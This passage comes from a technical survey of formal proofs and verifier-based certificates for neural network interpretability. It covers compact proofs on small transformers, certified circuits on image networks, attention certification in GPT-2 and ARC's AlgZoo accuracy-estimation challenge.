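Most of the remaining computation goes into multiplying out the 64 × 64 tables. A proof can avoid this for the QK circuit because one pattern, a number for each row times a number for each column, accounts for nearly all of its table. The pattern's singular value, which measures its size, is about 7,800, while the next largest is about 13. The pattern means that the model attends more to larger numbers, whatever the last number is. A proof that uses this pattern and bounds what is left over takes less computation and still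 guarantees 0.675.

The guarantee falls to 0.283 when the program also handles the leftovers and the direct path with as little computation as possible. It then has to bound the leftovers from the separate weight matrices without multiplying those matrices together, so it has to count small errors as if they all compounded, even though they may cancel. These proofs are the shortest only in the sense that the computation for these parts would grow more slowly with model size. At this size, every subcubic strategy takes about 2²¹ or 2²² operations, so most of the guarantee is lost for almost no reduction in computation.

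They could not shorten the OV part at all. They know that the head copies numbers, but not how it copies 64 different numbers through vectors of length 32, so every proof still has to multiply out the OV table in full.

### Does a shorter proof require more understanding?

Gross and colleagues think it does, and they measure understanding by a proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free values still needed to describe the model given what the proof assumes about its structure. Brute force assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 scores to fill in for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof uses the fact that the model consists of three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which leaves 12,800 entries, or close to 2¹⁴. The subcubic proofs leave about 2¹² or 2¹³ dimensions unexplained.

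Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but most of the trend in the table comes from the step from brute force to cubic. Among the proofs below cubic, neither number changes much. The OV circuit is perhaps stronger evidence for this link, because it is the only part that nobody could explain in detail and the only one whose proof nobody could shorten.

The 151 models also allow a test of whether a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter guarantee when the length of the proof stays the same. One pattern dominates the QK table in every model, but more strongly in some than in others, so a proof that relies on the pattern describes some models more faithfully. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this difference accounted for 41% of the variation in how much of a model's true accuracy the proof could guarantee. With longer sequences or a larger vocabulary,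 it accounted for between 22% and 42%. These results support the idea that more faithful interpretations give tighter guarantees, although more than half of the variation comes from something else.

Across different strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding guarantee less. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the pooled data. A proof that uses more understanding also compresses the model more, and imperfect compression weakens the guarantee. A fair comparison therefore uses proofs of similar length, such as the two sub-cubic proofs with and without the mean-plus-difference trick.

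If this is right, a proof can test an explanation as well as provide a guarantee about a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general method for judging explanations of how networks work, because the tightness of the bound reflects an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects its simplicity. Gross and colleagues concede that their own proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the models. Their theorems also don't bound the effect of rounding, although the researchers explain what such a bound would require them to prove.

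### Networks that combine rearrangements

The obvious next challenge was a network with nonlinear hidden units. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, took up networks with one layer of ReLU units that learn the operation of a group, which is a set of actions that one can combine and undo. In their main example, the actions are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name the single rearrangement z that has the same effect as the two together. Its score for each z is

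score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z)·ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where the sum runs over the hidden units.

Other researchers had already offered two conflicting explanations of these networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that each unit sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and treats all members of a class alike. Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. In the simplest case, the units' weights come from five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Every rearrangement only swaps these vectors with one another, and there is a unit for each pair of them.

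In an ideal network built this way, changing the inputs only relabels the answers. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a single run is enough to check them all. The trained network differs slightly from the ideal one, so the program also bounds how far its scores can deviate from the ideal scores on each pair. If the right answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and the deviations can reduce that lead by at most 4, the trained network is also right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible deviation. A false explanation cannot lead to a false guarantee, because it produces an ideal network so far from the trained one that the deviations exceed the margin.

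Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 trained networks, all of which are perfectly accurate. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. But it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, which brought the mean guarantee down to 50.4%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks don't fit the explanation. For instance, some lack units for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without a known departure of this kind, the mean guarantee was 91.7%.

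The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, although Stander and colleagues had supported it with ablation-style experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results still appeared to support it. An explanation can therefore pass such tests without being complete enough to account for the network's accuracy. But a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Stander and colleagues had described real properties of the units, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the idea into a program may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

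### An MLP layer as numerical integration

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that has an MLP layer with 512 ReLU units. The model does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, here one with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 = 11. The researchers fixed the attention at one half for each of the two numbers, which leaves the MLP layer as the only difficult part. Earlier explanations described that layer's input and output but checked the step between them only by trying every input.

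The model represents a number a as an angle, using cosines and sines of k·a for a few frequencies k. Averaging the representations of a and b gives waves in k(a + b)/2, but to score an answer c the model needs cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The MLP layer therefore has to double the frequency. Yip and colleagues noticed that each unit has its own shift φ on the input side and almost exactly twice that shift on the output side. Apart from a scaling factor, a unit contributes

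ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ)

The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If there were infinitely many units, the sum of their contributions would become an integral over φ equal to exactly ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)). With a finite number, each unit acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

This makes it possible to bound the layer's error. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance from the point where the unit samples it. Adding up these differences takes time proportional to the number of units, and the result holds for every a, b and c at once. The bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the true errors were 3% to 5%.

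A bound below 100% shows that the explanation contains information about the layer, but this one is more than nine times the true error at every frequency. It also applies only to the nonlinear part of ReLU, since the researchers treat the linear part separately. The main limitation is that it bounds how well the layer integrates, and Yip and colleagues do not derive from it how often the model adds correctly. Still, they discovered that when the main waves barely distinguish the right answer from the others, as happens for some pairs of inputs, a weaker wave at twice the frequency makes up for this.

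*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) later proved a stronger result on the same task, but for idealised networks rather than trained ones. It builds ReLU networks from cosine and square waves and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. The theorem supports the idea that the algorithm works. To apply it to a trained network of finite size, one would still have to bound the difference between that network and the idealised one, as Wu and colleagues did for rearrangements.

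### Deeper models

In all of this work, researchers had to devise a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to proving claims about larger models and outlines a way around it using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers of a model from a single set of sparse features. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would remove the need to devise a separate proof for each model.

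The recipe goes through the model one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant in the same way to track a worst-case deviation through an MLP layer. The new error reflects how badly the features at one layer predict the features at the next. To keep this computation small, the recipe treats each MLP unit as responding only to the feature that affects it most, and counts the influence of all other features as error.

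The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total influence on a unit. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 80%, but made the crosscoder's reconstructions about 20% worse. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, because the errors are too large by the time they reach the output. Pessimism in the proof is one cause. Another is that the crosscoder's reconstructions recovered more than 90% of the model's performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last, so the later layers don't yet have an explanation good enough to turn into a proof.

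Others have kept the model realistic by narrowing the range of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify statements about a transformer's attention, such as which positions receive the most, for all inputs within a bounded distance of a given input. These guarantees imply nothing about the model's accuracy on inputs outside that distance.

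## Which circuit claims can automatic verifiers certify?

The proofs described so far all began with people working out why a network behaves as it does. Neural network verification leaves more of the work to a general-purpose program called a verifier. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output. The verifier tries either to prove that no input in the region produces the forbidden output or to find one that does. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

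The absolute-value circuit, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is small enough to show the main techniques. Suppose the region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and any output above 1.5 is forbidden. A verifier can't try every x, so it calculates bounds. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Each stays between 0 and 1, so their sum must stay between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out outputs above 1.5. The bound is loose because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which never happens.

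One remedy is to split the region at zero. For positive x the second unit is off, so the sum is at most 1, and the same goes for negative x with the units swapped. Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line:

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 for every x, which proves the claim without splitting. If the forbidden output were anything above 0.5, no method could prove the claim, and a search would quickly find a counterexample such as x = 0.8.

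α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won this year's edition of the field's annual competition, combines the two remedies. It bounds units by straight lines, adjusts the lines to make the bounds tighter, and splits the region where they are still too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a proof, and accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the word "proved" also relies on the verifier's own code being correct. Rounding complicates matters further. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny amount, which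 meant that one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules only narrow this loophole. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, but its output may still miss by up to 0.0001 and earn full points, although such a near miss doesn't count against a tool that proved the property.

Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, but the best tools now handle some image networks with millions of weights.

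### Comparing a circuit with its model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to check claims about circuits. Their first claim is that a circuit agrees with its model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Write f_G for the model and f_C for the circuit, with everything outside the circuit set to fixed values such as zero. The claim is then

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region

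where δ is the largest difference the researchers will tolerate. The region consists of one or more images together with every version of them in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε.

Checking a whole region can reveal errors that a test at a single point misses. Suppose the circuit for the absolute-value network is ReLU(x) alone, with the other unit set to zero. At x = 1, the circuit and the model both give 1, so the circuit passes a test at that point. But the region from −1 to 3 includes x = −1, where the model gives 1 and the circuit gives 0.

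The second claim is about ablation. Faithfulness depends on the choice of replacement values, so Hadad and colleagues let those values vary. They run the circuit on a fixed input and let the parts outside it take any activations they could have in the full model for inputs in the region. In the example, the removed unit can take any value from 0 to 1. With the circuit's input fixed at 1, the circuit's output ranges from 1 to 2, so it can differ from the model's by as much as 1.

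Verifiers usually work on one network at a time, and both of these claims involve two. Hadad and colleagues get around this by joining the model and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. To check the first claim, they feed both halves the same input and forbid any difference between their outputs of more than δ. To check the second, they give the halves separate inputs and add connections that copy the activations of the removed parts from the model into the circuit. A third copy makes it possible to check both claims together. (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies replacement networks in a similar way, by bounding their difference from the original one layer at a time.)

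A certificate of the first kind does part of what step 4 of the 2020 argument requires, because it limits how much everything outside the circuit can affect the output. As with the rearrangement networks, if the circuit's lead is also proved to be larger than the possible deviation throughout the region, then the model picks the same answer as the circuit there. But most experiments by Hadad and colleagues bound only the score of the correct class. The scores of the wrong classes may differ by any amount, so even a certified circuit could classify an image differently from the model.

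### Results on image networks

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its parts one by one, from the last layer to the first, removing each part if what remains still passes a check. Hadad and colleagues ran this search with two checks. The sampling version compares the circuit with the model on three images of the same class. The certified version requires the verifier to prove that the circuit and the model agree on those images and on everything within ε of them. The researchers then used the verifier to test how many of the circuits found by sampling were also robust, meaning that they agreed with the model throughout the region.

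| Task | Parts in the network | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
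| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The sampling search took less than a second on each task. All the certified circuits were robust by construction, since the search that produced them accepts a removal only after the verifier proves it safe.

The low figures for sampled circuits are striking because the regions are so small. On CIFAR-10, the altered images look almost identical to the originals. But the sampling search used only three unaltered images. If it had also tested a few hundred altered copies, it would probably have found more robust circuits, though without a guarantee. The comparison therefore shows that agreement on a few images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby ones, but it is less informative about how well careful sampling would work.

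These networks are also tiny by current standards. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights, and each circuit accounts for its behaviour only on three images and the small region around each, not for how it recognises the digit 3 in general. When Hadad and colleagues made the MNIST region five times wider, none of the sampled circuits were robust. The certified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, so they explain very little because they include nearly the whole network.

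The required size of a certified circuit also depends on what the researchers want it to preserve. In one variant, the correct class had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. By that standard, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust, and they averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

For the claim about replacement values, the MNIST results are more favourable. 58.0% of the circuits found using zeros stayed faithful over the whole range of replacement values, as did 55.7% of those found using averages. All the certified circuits did, and they were slightly smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. On CIFAR-10, each certified circuit took about 90 minutes, and all three methods kept around 65 of the 72 filters. The percentages exclude cases in which the final check ran out of time, which were 31%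 of the total on CIFAR-10.

### Several minimal circuits in one network

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that will do, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The network combines its parts with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. Anything XORed with itself therefore cancels to 0. The parts are:

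v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
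| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two parts that it doesn't need. Without v₂ alone it computes x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but without both v₂ and v₃ it is right again. A search that removes one part at a time can't discover this. On the full network it removes v₆ and then gets stuck at five parts, whatever order it uses, although one part would be enough. (Hadad and colleagues present those five parts as an example of quasi-minimality, but the circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five breaks it.)

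The last two circuits in the table are harder to reconcile because they have no parts in common and suggest different explanations of the same network. In one, the network passes x₂ along, while in the other it mixes x₂ with x₁ and then cancels x₁ out. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither contains a superfluous part. Counting the duplicates, the network has five subset-minimal circuits. A verifier can certify that each is faithful, but this doesn't tell us which one to call *the* circuit. Choosing the smallest would pick one out here, but only by convention, since the full network computes all six parts.

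If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the one-at-a-time search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some part p of the final one. When the search tried removing p, the remaining parts would have included that smaller circuit. By monotonicity they would have been faithful too, so the search would have removed p. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR network, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ isn't.

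Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if a circuit has to pass both of their checks at once and two further conditions hold. The first condition, which is easy to arrange, is that the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region. The second is much more demanding: combining some parts' activations from one input with the remaining parts' activations from another must always give a combination that some single input produces. Even the absolute-value network fails this condition, because its first unit is active only for positive inputs and its second only for negative ones, so no input activates both. Trained networks seem unlikely to satisfy it exactly, since nearly all their units depend on the same inputs. The circuits in the results table have no guarantee of monotonicity in any case, because the search that found them made only the first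 check.

When monotonicity does hold, blocking sets also give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The bound is the size of the smallest selection that includes a part from every known blocking set. For the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. In some runs, the circuit from the ordinary search matched the bound in size.

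If a network has several faithful circuits, the one a search finds may depend on the examples it uses. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. The method runs any circuit-finding algorithm many times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and counts how often each part appears in the circuit. It keeps parts that almost always appear, excludes those that almost never do, and leaves the others undecided. If each run drops each example with probability 0.9, and the method keeps or excludes a part only when more than 95% of the runs include or omit it, then no five additions, removals or substitutions in the set of examples can change that decision. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the method estimates the percentages from a finite number of runs.

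This approach doesn't use the internals of the algorithm or the model, so it also works on larger networks, including OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. But it guarantees only that the search gives a stable answer, not that the circuit agrees with the model. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. They test their own method on artificial transformers whose circuits are known in advance.

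### Building a transformer circuit that a solver can check

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks because several of their operations are not piecewise linear. An attention head multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and then applies softmax, which involves exponentials. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each component, which requires division.

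Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, deals with this by changing the model. Softmax gives way to a piecewise-linear substitute, and the MLP layers use a variant of ReLU. For a circuit in such a model, Somani lists four claims that a solver can check over a declared set of prompts:

- The circuit makes the same decision as a short, readable program on every prompt.
- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't affect the decision.
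- For each connection in the circuit, deleting it changes the decision on at least one prompt.
- The decision stays the same if every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to ε.

Somani first verified all four claims for a transformer with about 8,000 weights. Its two tasks were to choose the right closing quotation mark and the right closing bracket, with 128 possible inputs for each. The circuits had three and six connections. But when Somani trained the same design again, the solver could no longer settle the fourth claim for either task, though it found no counterexample. The rescaling step was the obstacle, and the solver succeeded on a version trained without it.

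The next model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. Removing its rescaling steps made its predictions only slightly worse, but finding an exact circuit was much harder. In each of three rounds, Somani searched for circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. The bracket circuits were right on 247 of 256 new prompts, then on 255 of 256, and finally on all 512, but the last circuit kept all 144 heads. In the final round, a quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512. A single exception disproves a claim about every prompt, so even that score is not enough. Both tasks need essentially the same procedure, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference in circuit size probably reflects how the model happens to spread each behaviour over its parts.

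Somani concluded that at this scale researchers have to build the circuit they want to verify. For the quotation task, Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that choose positions by simple rules. Retraining the whole model around these programs first gave perfect accuracy, but removing both programs changed none of the model's decisions, so the model had learned to do without them. Somani then trained only the weights that carry information through the two heads and froze the rest. The resulting circuit needed only one of the heads and had three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and the remaining program to the output. The solver verified all four claims on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

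For the first three claims, one could simply try all 1,280 prompts, as Somani acknowledges. The fourth covers a continuous range, and without rescaling it comes down to one inequality:

lead of the right token > ε × Σᵢ |uᵢ − wᵢ|

Here u and w are the lists of weights that turn the final residual stream into the scores of the right and the wrong token. Shifting each number in the stream by at most ε reduces the lead by at most the right-hand side. If the lead is 3 and the sum is 150, for example, the decision can't change for any ε below 0.02. In the verified circuit, the decision on the least secure prompt holds for shifts of up to 0.015.

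These results apply to the rebuilt model on those 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them. The full model also doesn't depend very much on the circuit. Before any program was installed, the model got 1,256 of the prompts right with both of the original heads removed, and the rebuilt model does equally well with both programs removed, so some other route does the same job. The third claim is still true, because it is only about whether each connection matters to the circuit.

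A solver can also refute a proposed explanation of a circuit. Somani took a quotation-tracking circuit from the earlier work on weight-sparse transformers, trained a small ReLU network to imitate it, and looked for a program that would explain it. One program agreed with every example used to choose it, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which the program chose a double quotation mark while the circuit and its imitation chose a single one. Testing more examples might have turned up the same input, but the solver searches for disagreement directly.

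### Certifying attention near a single input

Zhang and colleagues leave the model's attention mechanism unchanged and certify weaker properties. For small changes to the vectors that represent an input's tokens, they certify three kinds of statement: that the same positions receive the most attention, that chosen positions receive at least a certain share, and that attention stays about as concentrated as it was.

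Much of their method's strength comes from using the fact that the shares of attention add up to 1. Suppose three positions have shares between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two positions to tie at 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the shares must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which proves that the first position has the largest share.

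The models range from a transformer with 1,218 weights to GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. In GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million, Zhang and colleagues re-examined two heads that earlier researchers had classified as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this in all 60 and the other in 36. When the numbers in the token vectors could change by up to 0.0005, the verifier certified that the first head's main target would stay the same in all 60 sentences, but it could certify this for the second head in only one. When the numbers could change by up to 0.002, it certified neither head on any sentence.

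Certification can fail because a head's attention really shifts or because the bounds are too loose. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues also searched for small changes that would move the attention. In the first layer of the small GPT-2, they certified 70.2% of cases and found no such change in 72.7%, so the attention really could shift in nearly all the cases they failed to certify. In the second layer, the figures were 47.9% and 78.1%. In the second layer of the medium model, they were 41.1% and 90.9%, which leaves about half of the cases undecided after about 45 minutes of computation per input.

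Results beyond the first layer also have a weaker basis. The method treats the earlier layers as roughly linear and adds an allowance for the resulting error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that bounds this error, but in practice they use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The resulting guarantee therefore isn't a proof in the strict sense, although their attacks found no false certificate in 450 trials.

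Stable attention isn't necessarily useful either. In the smallest model, trained on a task that involves finding a repeated token, one head's attention hardly moved under small changes to the input, while the other's followed them. Removing either head left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Under attack, however, the model did better with the less stable head than with the stable one, because the task requires attention to follow the input.

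The neighbourhoods are also very small. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certified region contains only one actual sentence. Zhang and colleagues tried a far wider region, spanning five paraphrases of a sentence, on BERT-tiny, a small sentiment classifier. Across three sets of paraphrases, they could certify the main target of attention in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other.

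## How much narrower are provable claims than the claims people want?

A guarantee about one sentence and inputs close to it is much narrower than the claims people want to make about a language model, such as that it never deceives its user. Claims about networks differ in scope in four ways: the size of the network, the range of inputs, the complexity of the property and the precision of the answer. The table compares two claims that researchers have established with one that nobody can yet state precisely.

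| Claim | Network | Inputs | Property | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right at least 95% of the time (Gross and colleagues) | 8,320 weights | All 16.8 million sequences of four numbers | The output is the largest number | A lower bound |
| A head keeps its main target (Zhang and colleagues) | 124 million weights | One sentence, with changes of up to 0.0005 in its token vectors | Which position gets the most attention | No exceptions in the region |
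| This assistant never deceives its user | Possibly trillions of weights | Every conversation | No agreed definition | No exceptions at all |

The proof about the largest number covers every input and has a complete specification, but the model is tiny and the bound is loose. On average the models err on 0.08% of sequences, while the proofs only rule out error rates above about 4.7%, nearly 60 times as high. This gap hardly matters when the task is picking out a number, but a claim that a model never does something requires a guarantee of 100%. If an assistant has a million conversations a day, a proof that it is honest in 99.99% of them would still allow a hundred deceptive ones a day.

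The claim about attention covers a much larger network, but it concerns only a single sentence and implies nothing about which word the model will produce next.

### From 32 weights to 432

The AlgZoo networks show how size limits what can be proved when the other dimensions stay almost the same. All the networks in one family have the task of finding the position of the second-largest number, with inputs drawn from the same normal distribution. After the ten-weight M(2,2), ARC next analysed M(4,3), which has 32 weights and four hidden units and takes three numbers as input. It is right 98.5% of the time.

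ARC thinks it more or less fully understands M(4,3). It defines full understanding through what it calls surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that an explanation relies on adds one bit to a total if it could just as easily have turned out the other way. Anything that remains surprising about the network's accuracy is added too. ARC counts the network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For M(2,2) the total is about 40 bits. More than half of that comes from one coincidence, the near-equality of two coefficients in each of the two middle regions, which probably took optimisation during training to produce.

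Checking regions one by one, as for M(2,2), would fail this test in a deep network, because the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights. For M(4,3), ARC therefore used approximate symmetries. If a symmetry is exact, a result for one region carries over to its mirror image without further work. The symmetries of M(4,3) hold only roughly, so ARC's analysis produced estimates of the accuracy. A theorem would also need a bound on how far each symmetry fails. The analysis did lead to a hand-set version of the model that is right 99.99% of the time.

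M(16,10) has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and has 432 weights. It is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for units whose job it could identify, and it found a few with the help of a simple identity:

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b; otherwise both are zero. The identity shows that a unit that subtracts one quantity from another also compares them.

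Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14 units. After rescaling, and with their weights rounded to whole numbers, they update as follows when the network reads a new number x:

h₂′ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄), h₄′ = ReLU(x − (h₂ + h₄))

Suppose that the sum m = h₂ + h₄ is the running maximum, meaning the largest number so far, or zero if none was positive. Then h₂′ is m, and by the identity h₄′ is max(x, m) − m. The new sum is max(x, m), which is the running maximum with x included. Both units start at zero, so by induction their sum always equals the running maximum.

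Three more units build on these two:

h₇′ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)

h₆′ = ReLU(h₂ − x)

h₁′ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

We can follow all five on the sequence 2, 5, 3, 1, again with rounded weights:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Unit 4 becomes active only when a new number is larger than all earlier ones. At the end, unit 7 holds 4, the gap between the maximum, 5, and the latest number, 1. Unit 1 computes the same gap but leaves out the number from two steps earlier, which here is the 5, so it holds 3 − 1 = 2. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest takes its place. The difference between units 7 and 1 therefore shows that 5 was the maximum and 3 the second-largest.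 Unit 6 leaves out the next-to-last number in the same way.

ARC extended the idea to a hand-set network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But that network needs 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-set version. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, so no short formula like those above describes them. Rounding also introduces errors: unit 1 depends on four other units, each with its own error, and ARC has not worked out how these errors add up. ARC can explain several parts of the network but cannot derive the 95.3% from those explanations.

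The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about a model. M(16,10) has about a twentieth as many weights as the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, yet only the transformers have proofs. Depth probably explains much of the difference, since the transformers have a single layer, while M(16,10) passes its state through the same weights and ReLUs ten times in a row.

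The size of current language models alone is an obstacle to proving claims about them, even when the inputs and correct answers are easy to define. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the example of maths problems generated at random from a simple distribution. A formula describes the inputs, and each answer is either right or wrong. We can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves such problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

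### Where the challenge on M(16,10) stands

When ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026, it challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of M(16,10) from its weights, with no more error than sampling would give for the same amount of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC suggested testing methods on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

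Two readers soon reported progress in the comments on ARC's post. One studied the input that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden units at each step. A formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this input, though nearer 95% on some subsets, using only the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. This reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

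The other reader, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any unit damages accuracy badly, so the network has little redundancy. It also seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. Simplified inputs make the mechanism much easier to see, but they remove the cases that any account of the 95.3% has to explain.

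Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate by deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that it was close. The approach is to work out which units are active at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, every step is linear, so the steps can be multiplied into a single matrix. The same idea produced the six regions of M(2,2), but not yet the estimate that ARC asked for.

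ARC's later results are about a different kind of network, one with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes the method that beats sampling on these networks, and it leaves trained networks to further research. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd, which is also about random networks. The challenge on M(16,10) therefore appears to be open.

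### Inputs without a formula

The bell curve completely describes the inputs to M(16,10), but nobody has a comparable description of the prompts people send to an assistant. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that no deduction could establish how often people ask for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests.

One way around this is to make the claim about every possible prompt. The set of all strings of up to 1,000 tokens is precise, and defining it requires no knowledge of users. But it includes gibberish that nobody would send, along with every prompt of that length an attacker might devise. A claim about all of them is much stronger than most users need, and a single counterexample makes it false.

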